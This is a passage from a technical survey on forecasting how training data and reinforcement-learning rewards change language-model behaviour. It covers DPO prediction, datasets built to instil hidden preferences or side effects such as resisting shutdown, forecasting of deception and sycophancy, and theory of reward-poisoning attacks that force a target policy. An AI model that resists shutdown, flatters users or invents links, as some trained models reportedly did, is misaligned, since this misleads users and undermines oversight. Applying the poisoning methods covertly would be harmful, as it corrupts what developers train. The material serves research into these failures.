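Bhalla and colleagues then ran DPO and compared the predicted changes with the real ones. The predictions explained 90 percent of the variation (R² = 0.9). Predicting from the type of prompt instead of the type of response explained 58 percent, probably because many prompt types made up only about 0.1 percent of the data. These figures are far higher than Liu and colleagues' results, but the task was easier. The prompts used to measure the changes came from Dolci, so the R² values mostly reflect how well the method predicts conduct in familiar situations.

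The researchers could also check the method's predictions elsewhere. It identified pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and after DPO the model did worse on standard safety tests. Inspecting individual prompt types revealed rarer problems, including flattery in answers about speculative physics and invented links in answers on sensitive subjects, both of which became more common after training.

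Predicting a problem didn't always make it easy to prevent. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out examples of questionable fan fiction, another problem they had predicted, but DPO still made the model somewhat more inclined to write it. They suggest that related examples elsewhere in the data strengthened a tendency the model had learned during SFT.

### Simulating training with an average activation

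A developer can also simulate a dataset's effect without training the model on it. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the model on each training example, recorded the activations at the last token and averaged them. They then asked the same model test questions while adding this average, multiplied by a strength α, to its activations at every layer. They used the answers to forecast how the model would behave after training.

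They tried this on data that contained no visible reference to a preference but had been designed to pass one on. These are the percentages of answers in which Qwen3-14B named the target as its favourite:

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

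The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The method predicted the right direction for Reagan but missed most of the effect, and for New York it got the direction wrong. Training on ordinary data lowered the New York figure even further, to 0.8 percent, so the drop seems to come from fine-tuning in general, not from this dataset. If so, adding an average activation can't reproduce it.

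For Qwen3-14B, the calculation took roughly a fifth of the GPU time needed for training. The reported accuracy is probably too high, though, because it is the best result from a range of strengths. With a new dataset, a developer wouldn't know which strength to use. The developer would also have to know which questions to ask, since the method only tests for behaviours somebody has thought of.

### Can people or language models tell from reading the data?

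In 2026, the research organisation Transluce released 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary post-training data but have side effects on eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, acting distressed and talking as if in the nineteenth century. For the accompanying paper, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick the behaviour each would induce. The results cover 168 predictions by 21 participants about 64 datasets.

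| | Named any behaviour the dataset induced | Named the behaviour it was designed to induce |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| Frontier language model | 86% | 57% |

Most datasets induced several behaviours, so random guesses were right half the time on the looser measure, and the model's 86 percent is less impressive than it looks. When the model missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 percent of the datasets induced. Giving that answer every time would have scored about 67 percent, which is higher than the researchers scored. The model also did far better than the researchers on the stricter measure, which is harder to game.

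Ye and colleagues searched for datasets whose effects are hard to guess, so people might do better on ordinary data. But everyone in the study chose from a list of eight behaviours. When language models had to propose four side effects of their own, none matched the intended behaviour for 19 percent of the full collection.

The researchers found all the datasets using one model with 1.7 billion parameters, then trained five other models on each. In 72 percent of cases, the behaviour became more common in all five, which suggests that many side effects depend more on the data than on the model. The share was 84 percent for datasets whose effects the language models had predicted correctly, but only 53 percent for those whose effects they all got wrong. The least predictable effects may therefore depend most on the particular model.

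### Forecasting whether anything will go wrong

Choosing the right behaviour from a list is easier than judging whether a dataset will cause a problem at all. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote over 5,000 questions of the second kind for *Alignment Forecasting*, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. The answer was yes only if training significantly increased the misbehaviour, and by more than harmless fine-tuning typically would. About 22 percent of the answers in the test set were yes.

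Frontier models did poorly when simply asked for a probability, with AUROC scores from 0.48 to 0.65. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5.

Chen and colleagues did better by dividing up the task. A language model inspected the dataset and rated how consistently it pushed towards the specific misbehaviour and how strongly it pushed towards misbehaviour of any kind. A logistic regression combined these ratings with the untrained model's rate of misbehaviour and how often that kind of misbehaviour had appeared in earlier training runs. This forecaster scored 0.80 on stronger models and datasets that the regression had not seen.

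The general rating contributed most. Its correlation with the number of kinds of misbehaviour that increased after training was 0.79, so it can roughly predict how broadly a dataset will affect behaviour, much like a row total. The choice of dataset also mattered more than the choice of model or misbehaviour. This fits the argument in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that researchers should study broad misalignment as ordinary generalization from data. But the datasets ranged from harmless questions about astronomy to examples written to instil a fault, so large differences between them are unsurprising.

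A forecast can be accurate for a whole dataset without identifying the examples responsible. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to help a language model remove suspicious conversations from 1,000 examples of ordinary chat data, then trained four models on the remainder. These models usually gave fewer misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions than models trained on all the data. The benefit was unclear in open-ended conversations, and the comparison with deleting the same number of random examples gave mixed results.

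## Which states matter most in reinforcement learning: arguments from transitions

In reinforcement learning, the model's choices help determine which situations it meets next, so the data change during training. A forecast made from a dataset assumes that they stay the same. Changing the feedback in one situation can also change how often the model reaches many others. If we know how situations lead to one another, we can calculate some of these effects before training.

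### How often a policy reaches a state

RL researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a according to its policy. It receives a reward R(s, a), and the transition probabilities determine which state comes next.

A language model fits this description if the state is the prompt plus every token written so far and the action is the next token. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses this setup. The transition just adds the token to the text. In a task with tools, an action might be a whole command, and the next state also includes the tool's output.

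The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35 percent of an immediate one. The occupancy of an action in a state is the expected number of times the policy takes it, discounted in the same way:

d(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(the policy is in s and takes a at step t)

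If a policy always takes an action at steps 2 and 5 and at no other time, that action has an occupancy of 0.81 + 0.59 = 1.40.

The expected return adds up rewards step by step. Grouping the same terms by state and action gives

J = Σ d(s, a) × R(s, a), summed over all states and actions

The derivative of J with respect to one reward is therefore the occupancy at that point. If an action has an occupancy of 3 and its reward rises by 0.2, the expected return rises by exactly 0.6, provided the policy stays the same.

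This is an effect on return, and conduct changes only if the policy changes. But many measures of conduct have the same form as J. For example, if the reward is 1 for harmful actions and 0 for all others, the sum is the discounted number of harmful actions. A policy change that shifts a lot of occupancy can therefore change conduct a lot.

### The reward change that reverses a choice

Suppose policy B has a higher return than policy A, and a developer raises the reward at one point x by δ. The return of A rises by d_A(x) × δ and the return of B by d_B(x) × δ. If A visits x more often than B does, A overtakes B when

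δ > (J_B − J_A) / (d_A(x) − d_B(x))

The change in reward at x needed to reverse the choice between two policies is the gap in their returns divided by the difference in their occupancy of x. If both policies visit x equally often, no change there can reverse the choice.

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Action A leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and action B leads to a state that gives 1.1. The return of A is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, and the return of B is 1.1 × 9 = 9.9. A policy that chooses A has a discounted occupancy of 9 in A's state, and a policy that chooses B never visits that state. Raising the reward in A's state by more than 0.9/9 = 0.1 therefore makes A the better choice. Action A itself has an occupancy of only 1, so a one-time reward for taking it must exceed 0.9 to have the same effect.

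Either change moves nine tenths of the agent's discounted time into a different state. A small change has a large effect at this fork because the two policies have nearly equal returns but lead to very different futures. If B's state gave a reward of 2 instead of 1.1, the recurring reward would have to rise by more than 1, ten times as much, to produce the same change in conduct. If both actions led to almost identical states, reversing the choice would have little effect.

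Changing the recurring reward looks nine times as effective as changing the one-time reward, but both changes alter the discounted total by the same amount, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. The comparison depends on whether we count situations or events. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) points out that changing the reward for an action in a state changes what the learner receives at every visit. A developer who edits a scoring rule can do this with one edit, while one who corrects rewards by hand has to correct each reward separately. An extra 0.2 on each of the first seven rewards in A's state would reverse the choice, but so would a single reward of slightly more than 0.9 at the fork.

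The size of the required change doesn't depend on how often the agent reaches the fork. If only one episode in a hundred gets there, the gap in return and the difference in occupancy both shrink by a factor of a hundred, so their ratio is still 0.1. But the effect on overall conduct is smaller, and a learning agent gets fewer chances to discover that the better choice has changed.

### Large changes that have no effect

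A developer can also alter rewards heavily without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide an agent's learning. They give each state s a number, its potential Φ(s), and add the following amount to the reward for every move from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the fork example, let A's reward state have a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0. Entering A's reward state then adds a bonus of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Each later step there adds 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, for a discounted total of −0.5 × 9 = −4.5. The bonus and the deductions cancel, so B is still better by 0.9. The absolute values of these changes have a discounted sum of 9, ten times the amount that was enough to reverse the choice. A developer who noticed only the entry bonus would expect it to reverse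 the choice, because on its own it would.

Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based additions to the reward always preserve the optimal policy, and that any other addition can change it for some transition probabilities. Someone who doesn't know how states lead to one another therefore can't rule out a harmful effect from these other additions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterised the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

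Rewards that don't cancel in this way have caused some well-known failures. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported that an agent learning to ride a bicycle, rewarded for progress towards a goal, learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly. Potential-based shaping would have penalised moving away from the goal about as much as it rewarded moving towards it.

### The least reward change that makes a chosen policy optimal

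The reversal formula compares two policies, but a policy is optimal only if it beats every alternative. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest change to the rewards that makes a target policy optimal by a margin ε. They had an attacker in mind, but a developer correcting an agent's behaviour faces the same problem. They measured average reward per step instead of discounted return, so the long-run share of time in each state replaces occupancy.

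They first showed that it is enough to compare the target with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. With 100 states and two actions in each, this means 100 comparisons instead of about 10³⁰. For each neighbour, which takes action a in state s, they define

χ(s, a) = (neighbour's average reward − target's average reward + ε) / neighbour's share of time in s

or zero if this is negative. It is the reversal formula with a safety margin. Lowering the reward for every rival action by its own χ always makes the target policy optimal, so some sufficient change always exists. Altering the transitions instead can be impossible.

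This also bounds the smallest change that works. If we measure a change by the most it alters any single reward, the minimum lies between α/2 times the largest χ and the largest χ itself. Here α measures how much the next-state probabilities overlap for the two least similar state-action pairs, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical probabilities. In the four-state environment in Rakhsha and colleagues' simulations, α is 0.1, so the upper bound is 20 times the lower one. The formula reliably gives a change that works, but that change may be much larger than necessary.

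The margin ε increases the required change most in rarely visited states, because it adds ε divided by the share of time the agent spends in the state. Without the margin, rarity cancels out, as in the fork example. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), an extended version of the work, includes the same condition. For a margin of 0.01, the added amount is 0.02 in a state where the agent spends half its time and 10 in a state it visits once every 1,000 steps.

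These results also cover some agents that are still learning. Rakhsha and colleagues considered learners whose average shortfall from the best possible reward falls towards zero over time. If the attacker alters rewards only for actions that differ from the target policy, the learner takes those actions less and less often, so the average alteration per step also falls towards zero. In their simulations, this forced the learner to follow the target policy with very little alteration per step on average.

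A reward can control an agent's conduct even if the agent hardly ever receives it. Once the agent has settled on the target policy, the penalized alternative actions have near-zero occupancy, so the derivative of the return with respect to their penalties is also near zero. Yet removing those penalties could reverse the policy when the agent next tried the actions. A developer who ranked rewards by their current occupancy would put these penalties last.

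The theory assumes that the attacker knows the environment and that every policy eventually visits every state. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends it to attackers who know neither the environment nor the learner's algorithm. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) drops a different assumption, that the attacker can change the reward for each action independently. It studies rewards that are linear functions of features shared by different states and actions.

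This restriction can make an environment intrinsically robust. If the target action's features are the average of two rivals' features, its reward is always the average of their rewards, so no alteration allowed by the restriction can raise it above both. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show how to test whether someone can induce a given policy with little total alteration by solving one optimization problem. If not, the total alteration must grow in proportion to the length of training.

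The test was also applied to standard deep RL environments, using a learned linear approximation of each. The environments it classed as robust were much harder to poison, though the mathematical guarantee covers only the approximation. Language models share parameters instead of a fixed set of features, but the same obstacle probably exists, because feedback on one action also affects others.

### Why transitions can't explain spread in single-turn training

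Many RL runs for language models consist of single turns, in which the model receives a prompt, writes one response and gets one reward. If we treat the whole response y as one action, that action does not affect which prompt comes next, so we can ask what the ideal solution looks like.

A common objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) derives the solution for a single prompt q:

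π*(y | q) = π_ref(y | q) × exp(r(y, q)/β) / Z(q)

Here Z(q) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The derivation rewrites the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the model and π*. That divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when the two are identical. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

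Every term in the solution refers to the same prompt. Suppose the reference model complies with a request 10 percent of the time, β is 0.5 and both answers initially earn the same reward. Raising the reward for compliance by 1 multiplies its weight by e², or about 7.4, and the ideal rate of compliance rises to 45 percent. The ideal answers to every other prompt in the training set don't change. Adding the same amount to the reward for both answers wouldn't change the ideal rate for this prompt either, because Z would grow by the same factor as their weights.

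OpenAI found that rewarding o3-mini for inaccurate advice made it misbehave on unrelated questions. This kind of spread has to come from the parameters that different prompts share, not from transitions between prompts. The objective doesn't specify an answer for prompts outside the training set, so the shared parameters determine how the model responds. Influence functions and activation methods are better suited to studying this spread than occupancy is.

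The formula also implies that a small reward changes an answer's probability most when that probability is near 50 percent. With β = 0.5, an extra reward of 0.1 raises the probability of an answer from 50 to 55 percent, but from 1 to only 1.2 percent. Similarly, a small reward can reverse a choice between nearly tied policies.

Many recent systems leave out the KL penalty. Without it, the best solution for each training prompt still doesn't depend on the other prompts, because it consists of the responses with the highest reward. However, nothing keeps the model near its starting point.

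### Early choices in longer tasks

In a task with several steps, feedback in one state can change the ideal behaviour in another, even if the two states share no parameters. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same solution to whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions), so the exponential contains the total reward for the sequence. If an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, this gives the ideal policy directly.

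Suppose the reference policy in the fork example chooses each action half the time and β is 0.3. A's return is 0.9 lower than the other action's, so the ideal policy chooses A with odds of e⁻³, or about 5 percent of the time. Raising A's recurring reward by 0.1 increases this to 50 percent, and raising it by 0.2 increases it to 95 percent. The developer changes the behaviour at the fork by altering only the reward in the later state.

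A single response also has this structure, because each token becomes part of the context for the tokens after it. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, provides evidence that a few tokens can redirect a response. The study compared a base model with 32 billion parameters to versions trained with RL on verifiable rewards, which are set by automatically checking the answer. One version's next-token probabilities were nearly the same as the base model's at more than 98 percent of positions.

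The team then had one model write a response, but took a token from the other wherever the two disagreed strongly. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the base model's accuracy was about 8 percent. Inserting an average of 38 tokens from the RL model, less than 4 percent of the response, raised it to the RL model's level of about 25 percent. Inserting about 29 tokens from the base model into the RL model's responses erased the gain. A second version of the RL model, trained with fewer constraints, reached about 45 percent, and the base model needed about 280 inserted tokens to match it.

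Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so no single token was decisive. But the first few swaps had a measurable effect, even though the original model wrote everything after them. Many of the inserted base-model tokens looked reasonable to a human reader.

This experiment shows which of the finished model's choices matter, but researchers have to change what the model trains on to learn which feedback produced those choices.

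### Training on only the most uncertain tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, tested whether a minority of tokens provides most of the useful training signal. They ranked tokens by entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible next tokens

Entropy is zero if one token is certain and 0.69 if two are equally likely. In more than a million tokens of reasoning by Qwen3-8B, over half had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. The most uncertain tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "thus", which can change the direction of an argument. The least uncertain tokens often completed a word or a mathematical expression.

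The researchers trained three base models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. In one condition every token contributed to the updates, and in the other only the 20 percent with the highest entropy did. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Base model | All tokens | Highest-entropy 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 |

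Training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the other 80 percent of tokens gave much worse results. Wang and colleagues conclude that high-entropy tokens produce nearly all of the improvement in reasoning.

Training on part of a response without losing accuracy doesn't prove that the chosen part matters more than the rest. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, trained Qwen3-8B on a random half of the tokens, doubled their weight to compensate, and matched ordinary training. As with whole examples, the fair comparison for a chosen subset is a random subset of the same size.

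Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Is Not Enough*, made this comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, with three training runs per condition:

| Tokens used for training | Text mathematics (AIME 2024) | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.0 | 56.5 |
| Highest-entropy 20% | 21.4 | 56.2 |
| Random 20% | 16.4 | 56.0 |

For text, choosing tokens by entropy clearly beat choosing them at random. Its advantage over using every token was small, and individual runs overlapped. For visual reasoning, all three approaches gave almost the same result. One reason may be that seeing the image makes a model more confident about some important tokens. The 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy included only 59 percent of the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers added noise to the image.

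The results for random selection are hard to reconcile with Sang and colleagues' findings. In Jin and colleagues' text experiment, using a random 80 percent of tokens gave a score of 17.4, well below the 20.0 for all tokens. The two studies used different models, training data and weighting, and any of these could explain the discrepancy.

### Uncertain tokens and consequential ones

A fork matters only if its branches lead to different results, and entropy doesn't measure that. A model might be undecided between "so" and "thus" although either leads to the same answer. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, therefore measured a token's forking value, which is how much the probability of a correct final answer varies with the choice of that token. If there are two possible tokens, with probabilities p and 1 − p and later success rates of Q₁ and Q₂, then

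forking value = p(1 − p) × (Q₁ − Q₂)²

If two possible tokens lead to success rates of 80 and 40 percent, the forking value is 0.04 when the model picks each equally often and 0.0016 when it picks one of them 99 percent of the time. The value is zero if both tokens lead to the same success rate.

The expected forking values in a response sum to V(1 − V), where V is the model's success rate on the prompt. The total is therefore 0.25 for a prompt the model answers correctly half the time, 0.09 at a success rate of 90 percent, and zero for a prompt it always or never gets right. The share from early tokens depends on how much of the outcome they settle, so they have no automatic advantage.

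To estimate these values, the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B-Base at chosen positions, tried several next tokens and let the model finish each version. The fifth of tokens with the highest entropy held 68 percent of the total forking value in correct responses and 63 percent in wrong ones. Entropy is therefore a useful guide, but about a third of the value lies outside the group it selects. The difference in success rates between branches was roughly constant across tokens, except in the top 2.5 percent, where it was larger. High-entropy tokens had larger forking values mainly because the model was more likely to choose differently there.

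How researchers select the tokens also matters. Wang and colleagues took the most uncertain fifth of tokens across a whole batch of responses. A long, uncertain and wrong response can then keep most of its tokens while a short, confident and correct one loses nearly all of them. Zhao and colleagues compared this with taking the top fifth of each response separately. Separate selection gained 8 to 13 percentage points on three benchmarks, with one run per condition. Batch-wide selection did worse than training on all tokens in that comparison, but it did better on two of the three benchmarks with the original training script, so the original result evidently depends on details of the training set-up.

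Other studies give reasons not to treat entropy as a measure of importance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that failed responses have higher token entropy than successful ones, and that overall entropy doesn't consistently predict how well models reason. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) cites work in which most high-entropy tokens were not planning tokens and selecting by entropy did no better than chance after researchers removed confounding factors.

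Low entropy still limits a token's current effect. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) uses such a limit to explain the 80/20 result, since a token the model is almost certain to choose can't account for much of the variation in its rewards. But this limit applies to the model's current behavior. If the model picks an alternative once in 1,000 responses and that alternative would turn certain failure into certain success, the forking value is only 0.001, yet making the alternative common would greatly raise the success rate. *Sparse but Critical* found that DAPO did change some tokens the base model had been confident about.

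All these experiments measure accuracy, mostly in mathematics. The tokens that most affect whether a response is honest may not be the ones that most affect whether it is correct, so a developer worried about honesty or sabotage would need to repeat the branching measurement with a different outcome, such as whether the response ends in a lie.

### Unvisited states and unfinished training

RL can learn only from what the model does during training. Zhao and colleagues trained for 400 updates, each using 128 prompts with 16 responses per prompt, so each run produced about 819,000 responses. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a response would never appear in 44 percent of such runs. In the runs where it never appeared, changing its reward would have no effect, even if the new reward made it by far the best action.

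GRPO also learns nothing from a prompt if every sampled response gets the same reward, because it compares each reward with the group's average. DAPO discards these prompts. A developer who changes the rewards for a situation therefore has to check that the model will reach that situation and, once there, will try responses that get different rewards.

Even when the model does try an action, training may end long before the policy becomes optimal. Suppose A's recurring reward in the fork example rises from 1 to 1.2, making A's return 10.8 while B's is still 9.9. A single parameter controls the probability of choosing A, and training follows the exact gradient of the expected return with a learning rate of 0.1. If the policy starts by choosing A 10 percent of the time, it takes about 150 updates to reach 50 percent. If it starts at 0.1 percent, it takes about 11,000. The optimal policy is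 the same in both cases, but after 1,000 updates the model that started at 10 percent would almost always choose A, and the one that started at 0.1 percent would still almost always choose B.

Changes that do not alter the optimal policy can also affect an agent's conduct during training. Wiewiora (2011) proved that potential-based shaping produces the same updates as starting the learner with different estimates of each state's value. With a potential of 5 on the rewarded state that A leads to, an agent that has tried each action once behaves as though A were worth an extra 4.5. It will favour A until it has learned enough about both states to correct the error. If training stops before then, the shaping will have changed the agent's conduct, even though it would not affect a fully trained agent.

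## Attribution when the model generates its own training data

In online reinforcement learning, the current model generates the responses that it trains on next. A single reward can therefore affect the finished model both directly, by changing the parameters as a demonstration does in SFT, and indirectly, by changing the responses that the model later generates and trains on. Influence functions cover only the direct effect.

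### Replay and recollection

To measure how much one reward in the middle of a run affected the final model, a developer can cancel the update from that reward and then finish the run in one of two ways. Replay trains the altered model on the recorded data, while recollection lets it gather new data. The two methods give the same result with a fixed dataset but can differ in online RL. Recollection is closer to what happens when a developer corrects a reward and trains again.

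Rege compares them in a two-armed bandit, a task in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions, or arms, and sometimes receives a reward of 1. The policy is a single number p, the probability of choosing arm 1. Each reward changes the log-odds of p:

after a reward on arm 1: new log-odds = old log-odds + η/p

after a reward on arm 0: new log-odds = old log-odds − η/(1 − p)

Without a reward, p stays the same. Dividing by the probability of the chosen arm compensates for the learner trying unlikely arms less often.

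Suppose p starts at 0.5 and the step size η is 0.5. A reward on arm 1 raises the log-odds from 0 to 1 and p to 0.73. If the developer cancels that update, p stays at 0.5, so the learner's next observation comes from a different distribution.

We can carry the example through a second round by assuming that both arms always pay:

| | Share of arm 1 in the second round's data | Average final p |
|---|---|---|
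| Original run | 73% | 0.70 |
| First update cancelled, replay | 73% | 0.61 |
| First update cancelled, recollection | 50% | 0.50 |

The estimated effect of the first reward is 0.09 with replay, less than half the 0.20 from recollection. In replay, the altered learner still trains on data with a surplus of arm 1, although that surplus exists only because of the reward the developer cancelled.

### How replay can get the sign wrong

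Rege proves that the two effects can have opposite signs. In the proof, p starts at 0.25 and a reward on arm 1 raises it to exactly 0.5. If the next step size is 1.5, arm 1 always gives a reward, and arm 0 gives one 90 percent of the time, then weighting the first reward slightly more lowers the average final p at a rate of 0.01 per unit of weight under replay and raises it at a rate of 0.23 under recollection.

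The negative sign comes from dividing by the probability of the chosen arm. If p is slightly higher at the start of the second round, a reward on arm 1 raises the log-odds by less and a reward on arm 0 lowers them by more. With such a large step, these changes outweigh the higher starting value. Under recollection, a higher p also makes the learner choose arm 1 more often. A reward on arm 1 takes p to 0.95 and a reward on arm 0 takes it to 0.05, so this change in choices matters far more.

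Rege also explains the reversal informally, saying that a learner gets no reward from the worse arm and corrects itself. That explanation doesn't fit this update rule, because a zero reward changes nothing under it.

### What recorded data can reveal

Rege proves that no method can work out the recollection effect from recorded data in every environment, even given the probability of every possible future in the original run and the result of replaying each one. In the counterexample, the final behaviour is the last observation, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Replaying a recorded observation always reproduces it, so the first event has no replay effect. But the environment might produce more 1s for an altered learner, and a developer can't tell from the unaltered learner's data how many more.

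The recollection effect becomes recoverable if the learner affects the future only through its actions and the developer knows the probability of each action under both versions of the learner. The developer replays every recorded future and gives each result a weight:

weight = product over later actions of (altered learner's probability of the action / original learner's probability)

In the two-round example, a recorded choice of arm 1 gets a weight of 0.5/0.73 = 0.68, and a recorded choice of arm 0 gets 0.5/0.27 = 1.86. The weighted average of the replay results is 0.50, the same result as recollection gives. The method also requires overlap, meaning that the original learner could have produced every future that the altered learner could produce.

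A language model's token probabilities are known, so training with fixed prompts and a fixed scoring program meets these conditions. It would no longer meet them if people chose new prompts after trying the latest model outside the recorded conversations. Long responses also cause a practical problem. If the altered model is 1 percent more likely to choose each of 1,000 recorded tokens, the weight is about 21,000, so a few recordings could dominate the average.

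Replay is sometimes nearly right. For the bandit, Rege shows that if p stays away from 0 and 1 and the steps are small enough, the gap between replay and recollection is at most proportional to the square of the learning rate. But this limit also grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds, and it becomes very large when probabilities are close to 0 or 1, as they are for many tokens.

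### Scoring the experience from one round

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm, alternates between gathering a buffer of experience and training on it for several steps. The data don't change within a round, so replay and recollection don't differ until the next buffer. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to define local scores, which estimate how each record in a buffer affects that round's training.

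They score each record by gradient similarity, as in TracIn. To measure how well the agent performs, they use

f = average over the buffer of log π(a | s) × advantage

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and the advantage is an estimate of how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

In FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent has to avoid holes, many of the most harmful records had an advantage estimate with the wrong sign, so training rewarded bad moves or penalised good ones. The kind of record with the most influence changed during training. For a simulated driver learning to slow down behind another car, the most influential records at first just paired the right action with a high advantage. Later, they came from similar traffic situations, and by the end there was no clear pattern.

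Hu and colleagues then dropped the most harmful records before training on each buffer. This matched ordinary PPO's performance in 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds, while dropping random records did worse than dropping none. They chose the best of several filtering levels for each environment, so a developer who couldn't run that search would probably gain less. They also trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to write less toxic text. Dropping about half of the responses cut the total running time by roughly three quarters.

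These results show that local scores can improve training. But as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, because they leave out everything that happens after the round ends.

### Following an event into later rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, estimate the effect of removing one sample from one update and continuing through several rounds, with new data in each. They track Δ, the shift in the parameters that the removal causes. It starts as the removed sample's share of the update, and each update in a later round changes it as follows:

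new Δ = (I − ηH) × old Δ + B × (Δ at the start of the round)

The optimization term, (I − ηH) × old Δ, describes how the shift shrinks or grows as training continues on the same data. H is the average Hessian of the loss on the current batch. The sampling term, B × Δ, accounts for the change in the data. For each sample x in the batch, it estimates how much likelier the shifted policy was to produce x, then changes the weight of that sample's gradient accordingly:

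B = −η × average of ∇L(x) ∇log P(x)ᵀ

The estimated effect on a behaviour measure is the dot product of its gradient with the final Δ.

Suppose a model has one parameter, the removal shifts it by 0.10, each round has one update, and ηH is 0.2. The optimization term leaves a shift of 0.08 after the next round. If the new data reinforce the shift enough to add 0.01, the total is 0.09. This small addition compounds over rounds. If the same proportions hold for ten rounds, the shift ends at 0.035 with the sampling term and 0.011 without it.

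To test the estimates, Liu and colleagues used two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, and two consecutive rounds of PPO. They removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples, retrained 32 times without each subset while letting the altered policy gather new data, and computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the sampling term | 0.191 | 0.218 |
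| RL-IF with the sampling term | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Following the shift through later updates clearly helped, but adding the sampling term made almost no difference. All the correlations are low, so even the best method explains little of the variation between subsets.

A sample that appears harmful over a short horizon can also prove beneficial over more rounds. Liu and colleagues found two such samples in LunarLander, where an agent has to land a spacecraft, and both had steadied the craft. Local scores, which measure only short-horizon effects, also tended to overrate samples from late in an episode. A filter that uses only local scores can therefore discard experience that would have helped later.

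Liu and colleagues built a filter that looks up to five rounds ahead. It runs ordinary PPO, scores every sample with the optimization term alone, drops the most harmful ones, then returns to the starting policy and trains again on the remaining recorded data. Across six control tasks, it needed 42.8 percent fewer rollouts (recorded runs of the policy) on average to match ordinary PPO. Scoring and retraining made each round take 62 to 128 percent longer, and on two tasks the method was no faster overall.

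On a toxicity task with the same language model that Hu and colleagues used, training with the new filter was more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as training with local filtering. At equal toxicity, the model trained with the new filter wrote text at least as fluent as the ordinary model's. The comparison may understate what local filtering can do, because Liu and colleagues set the discard ratio to 10 percent for both filters, whereas Hu and colleagues dropped every response with a negative score.

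### When changes in later data matter

The tiny contribution of the sampling term is compatible with Rege's proof that replay data can't determine the recollection effect in every environment. The LDS experiment covers two environments over two rounds, with a low learning rate and a penalty for large policy changes. The bandit analysis suggests the gap should be small in such conditions.

The filtering results can't settle the matter either, because retraining after filtering reuses the recorded data. A score without the sampling term suits this kind of replay, even if collecting the data again would give a different answer.

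Liu and colleagues also derive a limit on the sampling term's contribution over H rounds. Relative to the largest possible optimization effect, it is at most

(eH)^α − 1

Here e is about 2.72, and α rises with the learning rate, the size of the gradients and the sensitivity of the action probabilities to the parameters. If α is 0.1, the limit is 30 percent of the optimization effect after five rounds and 75 percent after 100. If α is 1, it is more than twelve times the optimization effect after five rounds. The proof also assumes bounded curvature and a learning rate that falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the event, so the result doesn't apply when the learning rate is constant.

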